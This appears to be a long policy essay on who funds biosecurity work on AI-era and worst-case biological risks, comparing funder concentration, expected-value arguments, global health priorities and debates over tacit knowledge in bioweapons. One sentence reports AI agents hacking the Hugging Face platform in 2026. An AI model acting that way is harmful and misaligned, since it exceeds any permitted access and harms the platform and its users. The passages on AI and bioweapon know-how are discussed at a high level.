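A list of funders can make an organisation's funding look more diversified than it is. One payment may appear under Good Ventures in a tax filing, Open Philanthropy in a grant announcement and Coefficient Giving on a newer web page.

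Intermediaries also make the money harder to count. According to the bulletin, some money appears twice in its table, for instance when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making its own grants in 2026. Another new grantmaker, Lightcone Commons, started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Moskovitz's money might therefore fund grants from Coefficient Giving, BlueDot and Lightcone Commons.

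Coefficient Giving has widened its sources only modestly so far. It directed more money in 2025 than in any earlier year, but only about a fifth came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. When Tuna described the new approach to Stanford PACS, she gave two examples of funds with several donors, one working on lead poisoning and the other on economic growth.

Muehlhauser was on the funding side and Matheny on the receiving side of large grants to two institutions, first CSET and then RAND. The two institutions therefore shared a leader and a main donor in this area, which matters to anyone who counts them as two independent judgements in favour of an idea. The overlap does not mean that either institution's work was poor, or that Muehlhauser was wrong to trust someone whose record he knew.

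Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* shows about $1 million from Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to the same RAND centre that received $6 million from Open Philanthropy. Tallinn and Moskovitz made separate fortunes, so the centre could keep one donor's support if it lost the other's. Both men's grantmakers put catastrophic risk first, though, so having both donors protects the centre's budget better than it protects the centre from a blind spot they share.

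### Two ways to measure concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest donor's share of an organisation's budget, but it doesn't show where the rest of the money comes from. An organisation can survive losing a donor who gives 40% much more easily if another gives 35% than if the rest comes from dozens of small gifts that take constant work to renew.

The effective number of funders takes every donor into account. Write each donor's share as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

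effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If an organisation gets 80% of its money from one donor and 10% from each of two others, its funding is about as concentrated as if it had 1.5 equal funders. The squares of the three shares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.66, and 1/0.66 is about 1.5. Three equal funders would give exactly three. Economists use the same sum of squares to judge whether a few companies dominate a market.

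Squaring the shares gives large donors most of the weight, so if the largest share is s, the effective number of donors is at most 1/s². An organisation that gets 80% of its money from one donor stays below 1.6 however many small donors it recruits. Coefficient Giving, which got roughly 80% of its 2025 money from one couple, comes out at about 1.5.

#### SecureBio

Grantable's *Securebio Inc* traces $4.6 million in grants to SecureBio from eight funders in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $1.93 million, or 42%. Aphorism gave 25%, Founders Pledge gave 19%, and the other five gave the rest. The effective number of funders is 3.5, meaning that funding is as concentrated as if 3.5 funders had given equal amounts, which is healthy for a young non-profit.

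However, that calculation leaves out the $4 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in November 2024. The only Good Ventures payment in the 2024 data is $507,000 for early warning. Counting the full award from the day it was made raises Good Ventures' share to 69% and lowers the effective number to about two. Both methods are valid, since payments show who funded SecureBio in those years and awards show whose commitments it was relying on when it made plans.

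The tax data also miss some income. Cause IQ, another service that compiles tax returns, shows that SecureBio received $4.25 million in contributions in 2023, about $750,000 more than Grantable traces to named funders for that year. The gap was probably wider in 2024. Grantable's *Securebio Inc* lists total assets of $8.5 million, up about $3.6 million in a year when traced grants totaled only $1.1 million. The unpaid part of the $4 million award may explain much of the difference, since charities often record a firm promise before the money arrives.

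These figures are imperfect, but they show that Aphorism and Founders Pledge alone gave SecureBio more than $2 million. Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Organizations* therefore overstates Open Philanthropy's share of SecureBio's funding at about 100%, apparently because it identified almost no other donors. The mix changed again when the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million, restricted to detection, which SecureBio announced in *Building a Three-Day Early Warning*. That grant is nearly twice the total of Open Philanthropy's recorded grants to SecureBio.

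#### CSET

CSET's *Funding Policy* lists donors in bands instead of giving exact amounts. The donors below $1 million include the Sloan and Rockefeller foundations, Microsoft, Apple and some anonymous donors. Donors in these lower bands gave at most about $6 million in total, assuming each entry stands for one donor. The Hewlett and McGovern foundations are in a higher band.

Open Philanthropy's two large grants to CSET total about $94 million, using the lower figure for the later grant and excluding the January 2021 award. Assuming the bands cover everything each donor has given since 2019, Open Philanthropy's share was above 80% unless the other donors in the higher bands gave more than about $17 million combined. A share above 80% would put the effective number of donors below 1.6. CSET has a long and varied list of supporters, including AI companies, but its funding is probably still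 distributed much like the 80–10–10 example.

#### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank that works on AI and biosecurity. Its 2024 deal with Open Philanthropy was meant to attract other donors. The think tank's *New grant announcement and match fund now live* (2024) announces £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million from Open Philanthropy to match other donations pound for pound.

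If the campaign succeeded completely, others would give £3 million and Open Philanthropy £7 million, or 70% of the total. The effective number of donors would be between 1.7, if all the other money came from one donor, and two, if it came from very many. This is better than having a single donor, but if the same people had given £3 million without any matching, Open Philanthropy's share would have been only 57%. Matching gives fundraisers a strong pitch and brings in more money, but the original donor remains the largest.

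| Organisation | Money counted | Largest donor's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, 2023–2024 | Payments traced in tax filings | 42% | 3.5 |
| SecureBio, 2023–2024 | The same, plus the $4 million award | 69% | 2.0 |
| CSET, 2019–2025 | Grants and published donor bands | Probably above 80% | Probably below 1.6 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, from 2024 | The grant and a fully used match | 70% | 1.7 to 2.0 |

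A donor's share of an organization's funding can depend as much on the denominator as on which grants are counted. Longterm Wiki's *Is EA Biosecurity Work Limited to Restricting LLM Biological Use?* lists $900,000 in general support from Open Philanthropy to Blueprint Biosecurity in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *Cause IQ — Blueprint Biosecurity 990*, Blueprint took in about $1.8 million that year and spent about $3.1 million, so the grant was half of its income but only 29% of its spending. Longterm Wiki puts Open Philanthropy's share at 82% for 2023 and 2024 together.

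### Whether a few donors fund most of the field

People often say that Open Philanthropy and its allies fund "most" AI-bio organisations. This could mean that most organisations have received some money from these donors, that most rely on them for the bulk of their budgets, or that these donors supply most of the money in the field. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

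Longterm Wiki lists eleven biosecurity organisations relevant to AI-era risks and reports direct Open Philanthropy grants to six. Two more have indirect links, bringing the total to eight. SecureDNA, which makes screening software, received help through SecureBio, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science grew out of NTI. The other three are the vaccine coalition CEPI, the Council on Strategic Risks and Red Queen Bio, a start-up whose $15 million first funding round OpenAI led. The list omits RAND and CSET, and adding them would strengthen the claim that funding is concentrated.

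According to the wiki, Open Philanthropy's share of funding is above half at only four of the eleven organisations, and the figure for one of those four, 100% at SecureBio, is wrong. The share is about half at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and 44% at 1Day Sooner, an advocacy group. These estimates are rough, and the result depends largely on which organisations are included. A list of university laboratories, government institutes and company safety teams would look very different.

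The claim about money is the hardest to support. CEPI alone has raised at least $760 million, far more than the roughly $90 million in Open Philanthropy funding that the wiki lists for the whole group. Leaving CEPI out of AI-bio is reasonable because it mainly prepares for natural epidemics. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is harder to leave out. The government has committed £100 million to it, which is of the same order as all of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity giving in the first eight or nine months of 2026.

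Donor data is better for AI safety, a larger neighbouring field with many of the same funders. If the estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* are right, Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70% of the listed money in 2025, and the effective number of funders was just under two. Under the bulletin's forecasts for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share falls to about 56% and the effective number rises to about 2.7, mostly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are expected to give far more. AI-bio funding may also be becoming less concentrated, though the double counting makes both fields look less concentrated than they are.

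Other gaps in the data make funding look more concentrated than it is. Lists of grants leave out contracts and fees. This made little difference for SecureBio in 2023, when it earned $18,529 from services, according to Cause IQ. It has since won government work. SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it, as part of a consortium, to develop tests for biological threats, after an earlier award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Foundation data may also miss money from companies. Scientific American reported that OpenAI has backed an NTI project on sharing information about AI-related biological threats across borders.

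Anonymous gifts could make funding more or less concentrated than the figures show. Two of SecureBio's eight funders, Vanguard Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, mainly manage charitable accounts for other people, so the filings list the manager rather than the donor. These two account for only 5% of SecureBio's traced money. For Sentinel Bio, the source of all the money is uncertain. If its donors are new to the field, it is one of the few real alternatives to Coefficient Giving, but an organisation that receives grants from both cannot check this from public information.

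## The funders' case for backing worst-case biological risks

Catastrophic-risk donors argue that a civilisation-ending pandemic, even if unlikely, could kill so many people that slightly reducing its probability would save more lives, on average, than many surer ways of doing good. Their case also depends on few others paying for prevention, and on private donors being able to do what governments can't or won't do yet, such as building expertise early and funding ideas that may well fail.

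### Why an engineered pandemic could be worse

COVID-19 caused tens of millions of excess deaths, and Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes it as far from a worst case. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), published two years before Snyder-Beattie joined Open Philanthropy, explains how a worse pandemic could arise. In nature, being deadlier often makes a pathogen spread less, so evolution is unlikely to produce one that is as bad as possible in every respect. But the worst traits exist separately. Untreated rabies is nearly always fatal, and the 1918 flu reached almost every community on Earth. Biotechnology might let someone combine such traits.

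They also gave the sceptic's reasons for doubting that a disease could cause extinction. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and get past every countermeasure. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie counters that a pathogen would not need to kill everyone directly. He compares civilisation to a bicycle, which needs momentum to stay upright. He also worries about slow detection, noting that HIV circulated for more than 50 years before anyone discovered it. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Snyder-Beattie personally puts the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe in our lifetimes at 1–3%.

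Past violence gives donors another reason to focus on the worst cases. A handful of wars and terrorist attacks account for most of the deaths from such violence. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, caused the vast majority of American deaths from terrorism. If biological attacks follow the same pattern, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest, a donor who wants to prevent the most deaths should concentrate on the largest attacks.

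### The expected-value argument

Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a pandemic that would kill 100 million people has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. That is 100,000 expected deaths a year, even though in most years nobody would die. A $10 million programme that cut this risk by 1% for one year would save 1,000 expected lives at $10,000 each. If the true chance were 0.01%, the same programme would save 100 expected lives at $100,000 each.

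The other inputs matter just as much, as these invented variations show:

| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Cut in the risk | Years of protection | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1 | 100 | $100,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | $1 million |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | $1,000 |

Berger wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000. The hypothetical programme saves a life for less than that only in the last row, where one purchase, such as a stock of masks, protects people for ten years.

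Millett and Snyder-Beattie did the same kind of sum with life-years instead of lives:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the programme, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each event, and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. They set C at $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of bringing the world's health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. They assumed this would remove 20% of the harm from smaller attacks but only 1% of the extinction risk, because anyone aiming at extinction would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical treatment. For extinction, L included the life-years of everyone who would otherwise have lived, assuming a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years.

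The estimated cost of saving a life-year was between 12 cents and $1,600 for preventing extinction, and at least $250,000 for preventing attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people. The highest estimate for extinction is more than 10,000 times the lowest, entirely because estimates of how likely extinction is differ.

Most of the advantage also comes from counting future generations. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5% a year, the cost per year of life saved rose to between $1,300 and $52,000 using their highest estimates of the risk, and to between $330,000 and $16 million using their lowest. Rich countries usually consider anything under $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life, and the two acknowledged that ordinary health care was better value on the low estimates. They put the break-even point at a yearly extinction risk of about 0.01%. Snyder-Beattie's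 estimate of 1–3%, spread evenly over 75 years, is 0.013% to 0.04% a year. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today could accept his estimate and still find the choice fairly close.

Since 2017 his team has become far more optimistic about what money can do. Wiblin said in his introduction to the interview that the team thought its four-pillar plan could at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes, and Snyder-Beattie estimates that three of the pillars would cost less than $1 billion. That is more than 10,000 times as much risk reduction per dollar as $250 billion for a 1% reduction. The comparison is rough, because the 1% was deliberately cautious and the $1 billion leaves out new medicines. Much of the current case also depends on masks and hardened buildings working as he hopes, and nobody has tried them together in a severe pandemic.

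### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving chooses causes based on their importance (the scale of the problem), neglectedness (the lack of other support) and tractability (how much a donor could achieve). Its *Strategic Cause Selection* includes reducing the risk of global catastrophe under importance. Its example of neglect is tuberculosis, which causes about an eighth as many deaths as cancer but gets roughly a hundredth of the research funding.

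Over the past decade the funder has come to weigh importance much more heavily and tractability somewhat less, because it found that causes that looked hopeless could become tractable a few years later. This favours biosecurity, where the potential harm is enormous but progress is hard to demonstrate. It also makes the choice depend more on the estimate of risk, which is the least certain part of the calculation.

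The funders argue that worst-case biological risks are neglected, even though biosecurity as a whole is not obviously so. The American government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. But Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. He gave this as one reason for working on biology instead of AI. He thought that even if AI carried a 30% risk of extinction, the shortage of people and the availability of practical defences could make biosecurity just as good a use of his time.

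COVID-19 did not bring in a lasting wave of new donors. *Global catastrophic biological risks*, a guide to the field, quotes Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins on "COVID fatigue" in government and describes the same fatigue among traditional funders. The field then lost millions of dollars more when charities linked to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed.

A field may also have few funders for a good reason. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out that other funders may know something about a cause that makes them stay away. Sloan's exit from biosecurity was routine, so it is only weak evidence of this. Governments' reluctance is harder to interpret, because legislators who won't pay for defences against an engineered pandemic may be short-sighted or may doubt that the defences would work.

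The evidence on tractability is mixed. In its early investigation, GiveWell found some encouragement in a 2011 report that gave American preparedness for a global biological crisis an F on five of seven criteria, because this left so much room for improvement. But donors may not be able to bring that improvement about. After COVID-19, Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team funded advocacy on pandemic preparedness, but most of the government funding that advocates sought never came. Berger has acknowledged that earlier spending on the field did not prevent a very poor global response to COVID-19.

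### Hits-based giving

The funder expects many such disappointments. Under "hits-based giving", a few very large successes make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that had more than a 90% chance of failing, if the expected value was high enough. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The two grants have the same expected value, so in principle the funder has no preference between them.

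Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* applies this reasoning to a minimum standard, developed mainly for global health. A grant should produce social value worth about 2,000 times its cost, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. A grant with a near-certain 3,000-fold return meets the standard, as does one with a 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return.

Risky philanthropic grants can produce enormous benefits. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick funded work that produced the birth control pill. But these examples don't show how many similar grants came to nothing. One of Coefficient Giving's own successes is David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which it first funded in 2017 and which went on to build AI tools for designing proteins. Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. His tools belong to the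 same broad family of biological design models that AI-bio researchers now examine for possible misuse, so the success of one Coefficient Giving programme may have created more work for another.

Berger likens the approach to venture capital, where perhaps 1% of investments produce all the value. Venture capitalists eventually learn which companies made money, but a biosecurity funder can't identify a pandemic that its grant prevented, so it could choose badly for decades without knowing it. Coefficient Giving tries to limit this problem by funding only projects with clear goals and visible outputs, and by having staff forecast the odds of success and check the results. Staff can then tell whether a mask project delivered its masks, but not how much safer the masks made people. The funder also suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which is a reason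 to prefer the less risky of two grants that look equally good.

### Building expertise before governments need it

Berger argued to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that donors can pay for expertise before a government is ready to use it, and that regulators could later hire the people those donors had supported. After AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start, to help analyse the breach. In a March 2026 letter, Berger gave another example, a training programme for AI safety researchers that began with a $250,000 grant and five fellows. The programme now takes around 100 people at a time, and by its own count more than 80% of its alumni work in the field.

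Both examples come from AI safety, where the results of early funding are easier to see. The closest parallel in AI-bio is SecureBio, which won work from American and European government bodies after private donors supported it.

Berger also thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but no majority behind them and no paying customers. He told Smith that seeming weird is a drawback, but that taking on such causes is a healthy role for donors. He usually cites causes that help people with no say in the decision, such as children abroad who need a malaria vaccine. Biosecurity fits this argument less well, because American voters would benefit from avoiding a pandemic. The stronger argument for funding it is that politicians get little credit for preparing for a disaster that doesn't come before the next election, and future generations can't vote.

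### The defence of concentration

Someone could accept all of these arguments and still want many funders. Coefficient Giving argues that leaving decisions to a few people makes grantmaking faster, and it once took a grant from proposal to approval in three days. It also argues that committees tend to filter out unusual ideas, and that there would be few breakthroughs if committees of seasoned professionals launched every start-up.

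Expertise is another reason. Specialists run its funds, and it will delay entering a field if it can't find the right person to lead the work. It also commits to each new fund for several years so grantees can hire and plan ahead. Berger expects more donors to bring pressure to be more cautious. He called this "somewhat appropriate" in his March letter, but he wants to keep making bets that look odd.

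The comparison with venture capital is less helpful to the funder here, because a founder whom one investment firm rejects can try dozens of others, while a biosecurity group that Coefficient Giving rejects has few places to go. *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, an essay about a different area of giving, largely shares the commentator Jack Lewars's worry that one funder with one mindset can spread a single error through a whole system. Backing 100 projects protects a donor if some of them fail, but it protects much less if the same few people chose all 100 on the same mistaken assumption.

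In his March letter, Berger praises staff who take responsibility for an entire problem, and names Snyder-Beattie as a model. He also warns of a related danger, that funders will think they have all the answers and fit grantees into their own plan, "almost like subcontractors". His safeguard is to fund any project that is cost-effective enough, whether or not it matches the funder's strategy, because grantees often know more about their own work.

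That safeguard is weaker in biosecurity, where staff have to judge cost-effectiveness without a measured outcome. Someone who thinks the four pillars are the wrong plan must persuade the team that wrote them. The 2026 call for proposals let outsiders make that case, but the same team chose the preferred subjects.

### Rob Reich's democratic objection

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, has argued with Berger about philanthropy for some 15 years. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records their public discussion on 9 July 2026. The magazine hosted the event, receives funding from Coefficient Giving, and says it keeps full editorial control.

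Reich objects that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, a form of power that people in a democracy should scrutinize before they are grateful for it. As an example, he said that Bill Gates saw a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to try the curriculum in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but doesn't have the money to act on them.

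He sees a legitimate role for big donors. They can pay for long experiments that politicians and markets won't support, gather evidence on the results, and then ask the public, usually through a legislature, to adopt what works. In his view, donors have to accept being turned down.

Berger sees giving through a billionaire's foundation as broadly similar to giving a few hundred dollars to charity, since both donors act on their own idea of a better world. He thinks requiring a public justification for all such giving would leave too little room for personal freedom. He also thinks Reich's focus on experiments is too narrow, because governments and markets fail to provide many useful things that don't need testing first.

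Reich accepted this as a description of why people give, but asked why it should entitle them to tax subsidies and so little accountability. Berger had already said that the American system favours rich donors, who can get a large subsidy on their gifts while many ordinary givers get none. Berger's reply is therefore a better defence of people's freedom to give their money away than of the subsidies and limited accountability that come with it.

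Reich recommended Coefficient Giving to new donors who want to give effectively and quickly without hiring a large staff. But he doubted very long-range predictions, and thought much of what donors say about events 300 years away is guesswork. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second calculation largely meets that criticism by discounting the future, but the case then depends on the near-term risk being fairly high.

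Research on unlikely catastrophes fits Reich's model well because it is slow and uncertain, and a government can later take up the results. A trial stockpile of masks also fits. Snyder-Beattie would go further and have philanthropists equip essential workers themselves if governments don't. Lobbying for new laws fits less easily. A legislature must approve a screening law, as Reich would want, but he also warned that donors come closer to plutocracy the more they try to change public policy.

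## The global health security case for different priorities

Many people in global health security accept that someone could engineer a pandemic but would spend additional money on naturally occurring diseases, which are killing people now. Work to stop these diseases also helps countries prepare for engineered ones. They also tend to think that the poor countries where outbreaks do the most harm should help decide what donors fund.

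### An outbreak nobody engineered

The Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is their most pressing example. The World Health Organization reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December in *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 was larger, and the current one had caused 1.5 times as many cases by the same stage, according to Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026).

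Scientists have known about the Bundibugyo virus, one of several that cause Ebola, since 2007. Jimenez and Nsofor (2026), in *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years*, argue that there was no vaccine because the world never invested in one. By the time a laboratory confirmed Ebola, there were already nearly 250 suspected cases and 80 deaths. Three weeks later, Maxmen (2026), in *‘We Live With Fear’*, reported that many clinics in the area were also short of basic supplies, including gloves, gowns, masks, tests and clean water. At one hospital, a midwife and a doctor had fallen ill after treating patients with similar symptoms, and nobody had tested any of them for Ebola.

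Uganda did much better. Its health authorities moved quickly after laboratories confirmed cases in May. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) describes how they had stopped the spread by September. Kenya and Nigeria have also contained the virus. All three countries contained it without an approved vaccine, which supports the view that ordinary public health work can stop a dangerous outbreak.

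In the DRC, health workers have been following up 79–84% of patients' contacts each week, below their target of 95%. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) reports that 335 of 512 deaths over about two weeks occurred outside treatment centres, a sign that many patients were found late or could not get care. But the DRC's outbreak is also far larger and is happening during an armed conflict. In *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic*, Gambino and Nabunya (2026) blame aid cuts, but also conflict, weak health infrastructure and the lack of an effective vaccine. Nobody can yet say how many deaths better funding would have prevented.

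COVID-19 was a harder test of general preparedness. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which NTI and the Johns Hopkins center helped to produce, ranked the United States as the best-prepared country, but it then had one of the worst death rates among rich countries. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma et al., 2023) adjusted for age and unreported deaths and found that better-prepared countries generally had fewer deaths, though the United States remained an exception. Laboratories and trained staff seem to help, but a government can have both and still respond badly.

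### Who sets the priorities

The heads of Africa's public health agency and of Wellcome, a large British health research charity, helped write a *Lancet* comment on the epidemic. allAfrica's *Emergency Funding Alone Is Insufficient to End Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) summarises their complaint that money for tests, vaccines and protective equipment arrives slowly and mostly after an emergency begins, and that the affected regions have little manufacturing or purchasing power. They want steady funding that lets African countries prepare before the next outbreak.

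The Pandemic Fund, which opened at the World Bank in November 2022, tries to give recipients more say. It pays for surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries, and governments apply for money based on priorities in their own national plans. Donor and recipient countries are equally represented on its board. At Coefficient Giving, by contrast, two people can decide on a typical grant.

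Giving recipients more control would probably move money towards ordinary outbreaks. A drawback is that governments in poor countries have the same reasons to neglect rare disasters as governments in rich ones. A health minister facing an Ebola epidemic is unlikely to spend much on mirror bacteria, even though an engineered pandemic might hit that minister's country harder than most.

Catastrophic-risk donors also have a fairness problem. Snyder-Beattie's proposed stockpile of 30 million masks would protect essential workers in the United States but would not help a nurse in Congo. People in poor countries could reasonably object if donors justified such spending by the danger to all of humanity but mostly protected Americans.

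### How the budgets compare

The Gates Foundation (2026) plans to spend $9 billion this year, about 70% of it ($6.3 billion) on global health. By about September, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team had directed a little over $150 million, or 2.4% of the Gates Foundation's global health budget.

The gap is much smaller for the Pandemic Fund, which reports that it has awarded $1.4 billion in grants since it opened, an average of about $390 million a year (Pandemic Fund, 2026). Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team had passed a third of that average with several months of 2026 left.

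| Funder | Money | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | $9 billion in 2026, about 70% for global health | Prevent deaths of mothers and children; end deadly infectious diseases |
| US government | About $9.4 billion for global health in 2026 | HIV, malaria, maternal health and outbreak control abroad |
| Wellcome | £16 billion planned over ten years from 2022 | Health research, including infectious disease |
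| WHO | $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 together | Set standards, support countries and coordinate emergencies |
| CEPI | Sought $3.5 billion for 2022–2026 | Vaccines against epidemic diseases |
| Pandemic Fund | $1.4 billion in grants since November 2022 | Surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries |
| Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team | More than $150 million in 2026 by about September | Prevent and survive the worst engineered outbreaks |

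These sums cover different periods, and only part of the larger budgets pays for outbreak preparedness. The Pandemic Fund also advertises an $11.5 billion portfolio, but $10.1 billion of that comes from other lenders and donors and from the recipient countries. Some of these contributors might have spent the money without the Fund.

Governments have cut far more than catastrophic-risk donors spend. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID) after cancelling more than 80% of its programmes. That August it cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. In January 2026 the United States left WHO, whose member states had already reduced its planned two-year budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Congress resisted some of the cuts and provided $9.4 billion for global health, well over twice what the administration had requested.

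Other governments have also been giving less. Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge* reports that the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria had hoped to raise $18 billion and its top donors reduced their support. However, CEPI (2026) announced €73.7 million from the European Union and $12 million from Singapore towards its work from 2027.

Funding comes much faster once people are frightened. In September 2026, a US-convened meeting of the G20 and other countries raised $2.9 billion for the Ebola response, according to allAfrica, about twice what the Pandemic Fund has ever awarded. The Pandemic Fund says countries have requested more than six times as much as it had available.

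Coefficient Giving's biosecurity spending in 2026 would have closed about 2% of the Global Fund's shortfall. Sums this small make it hard to believe that work on worst-case pandemics takes money away from existing needs, as some public health specialists fear. The loss of staff is a more serious concern, because experienced epidemiologists and laboratory scientists are scarce and a well-paid job on engineered pandemics could draw one away from a health ministry.

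Coefficient Giving is also a large funder of global health, so it belongs partly to the public health side. Berger told Smith that USAID had room for improvement but did "some real amazing work" before it was "catastrophically cut". In principle he can fund both causes, but he has to decide how much each one gets.

### Whether information is the main barrier

The case for worst-case spending is weaker if biological weapons are much harder to make than they look on paper, as several scholars have argued for more than a decade. These scholars emphasise tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing a task and can't easily write down. For example, an experienced scientist may see that cells look unhealthy long before a beginner would notice anything wrong.

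Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), examined an experiment in which American scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. She found that the work depended on hands-on techniques, built up in the laboratory over years, that a written method did not fully convey. Many people had taken the experiment as proof that anyone with a published genetic sequence could do the same.

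Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that organisation matters as much as individual skill. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, staff had written procedures and help from experienced colleagues, but still needed years to make the process work. Secrecy makes such problems worse because people can't freely share what they have learned. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years, yet its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody, and it used a chemical weapon in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

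In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris made the related argument that policymakers had wrongly treated engineers' hopes of making biology easy as a description of how laboratories already worked. They also questioned the common assumption that terrorists want biological weapons capable of mass killing.

This research is better evidence about amateurs than about experts or governments. The Soviet programme did eventually produce weapons. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. That scientist already had the skills Aum lacked. Someone with those skills might need AI only for the parts of a project outside their specialty.

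AI may also supply some of the know-how that beginners lack. A chatbot can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which used to require an experienced colleague. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments place too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier. They note that people without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011, have carried out difficult technical projects. In their view, much of the knowledge that scholars call tacit can be put into words. They found that models available in 2024 could already give accurate guidance on recovering poliovirus from synthetic DNA, the same kind of work that Vogel had studied.

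People with accurate guidance may still fail to complete an experiment. Explosives are also a poor guide to living organisms, which can die or change for reasons that are hard to see. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit in laboratory work in their trial, which used older models.

AI's effect on organisation is harder to predict. One person with several AI agents might need fewer accomplices, and would lose less knowledge when somebody left. But the agents can't handle samples unless someone gives them control of laboratory equipment, and a company might notice a plotter using its model. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explain past failures well, but their cases are weaker evidence about a group that has an expert adviser available at any hour, because no earlier group had one.

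### Where the two sides really disagree

Some of the dispute is about probability. Outbreak specialists can point to a long record in which natural outbreaks caused nearly all the deaths, but that record can't rule out a rare catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophic biological attack had been 1% every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 44%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 92%. The absence of an attack is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but weak evidence for choosing among lower estimates.

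Two people could agree on the probability of extinction and still make different choices. In the funders' expected-value calculation, a tiny reduction in that probability can outweigh thousands of deaths that a clinic would prevent with near certainty. A health official may reasonably refuse to put a guess that nobody can check ahead of patients the clinic can count. Catastrophic-risk donors answer that ignoring the guess means treating the risk as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. I don't think more data can settle this disagreement, because it is partly about values.

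The two sides could disagree much less if preparing for the worst case also prepared for ordinary outbreaks. Respirators, sequencing and vaccines are useful examples for checking how often it does.

### Respirator stockpiles

Coefficient Giving told applicants in 2026 that its biosecurity team's grantees include ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for people who run critical infrastructure. Such a stockpile would also be useful in an influenza pandemic or another outbreak like COVID-19. Hospitals could use the same respirators against tuberculosis.

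The masks would help much less against Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with sick people's body fluids. Health workers in Congo needed gloves, gowns and face protection at least as much as clean air. Travel bans and fighting had also disrupted their supplies, so equipment in a foreign warehouse might not have reached them.

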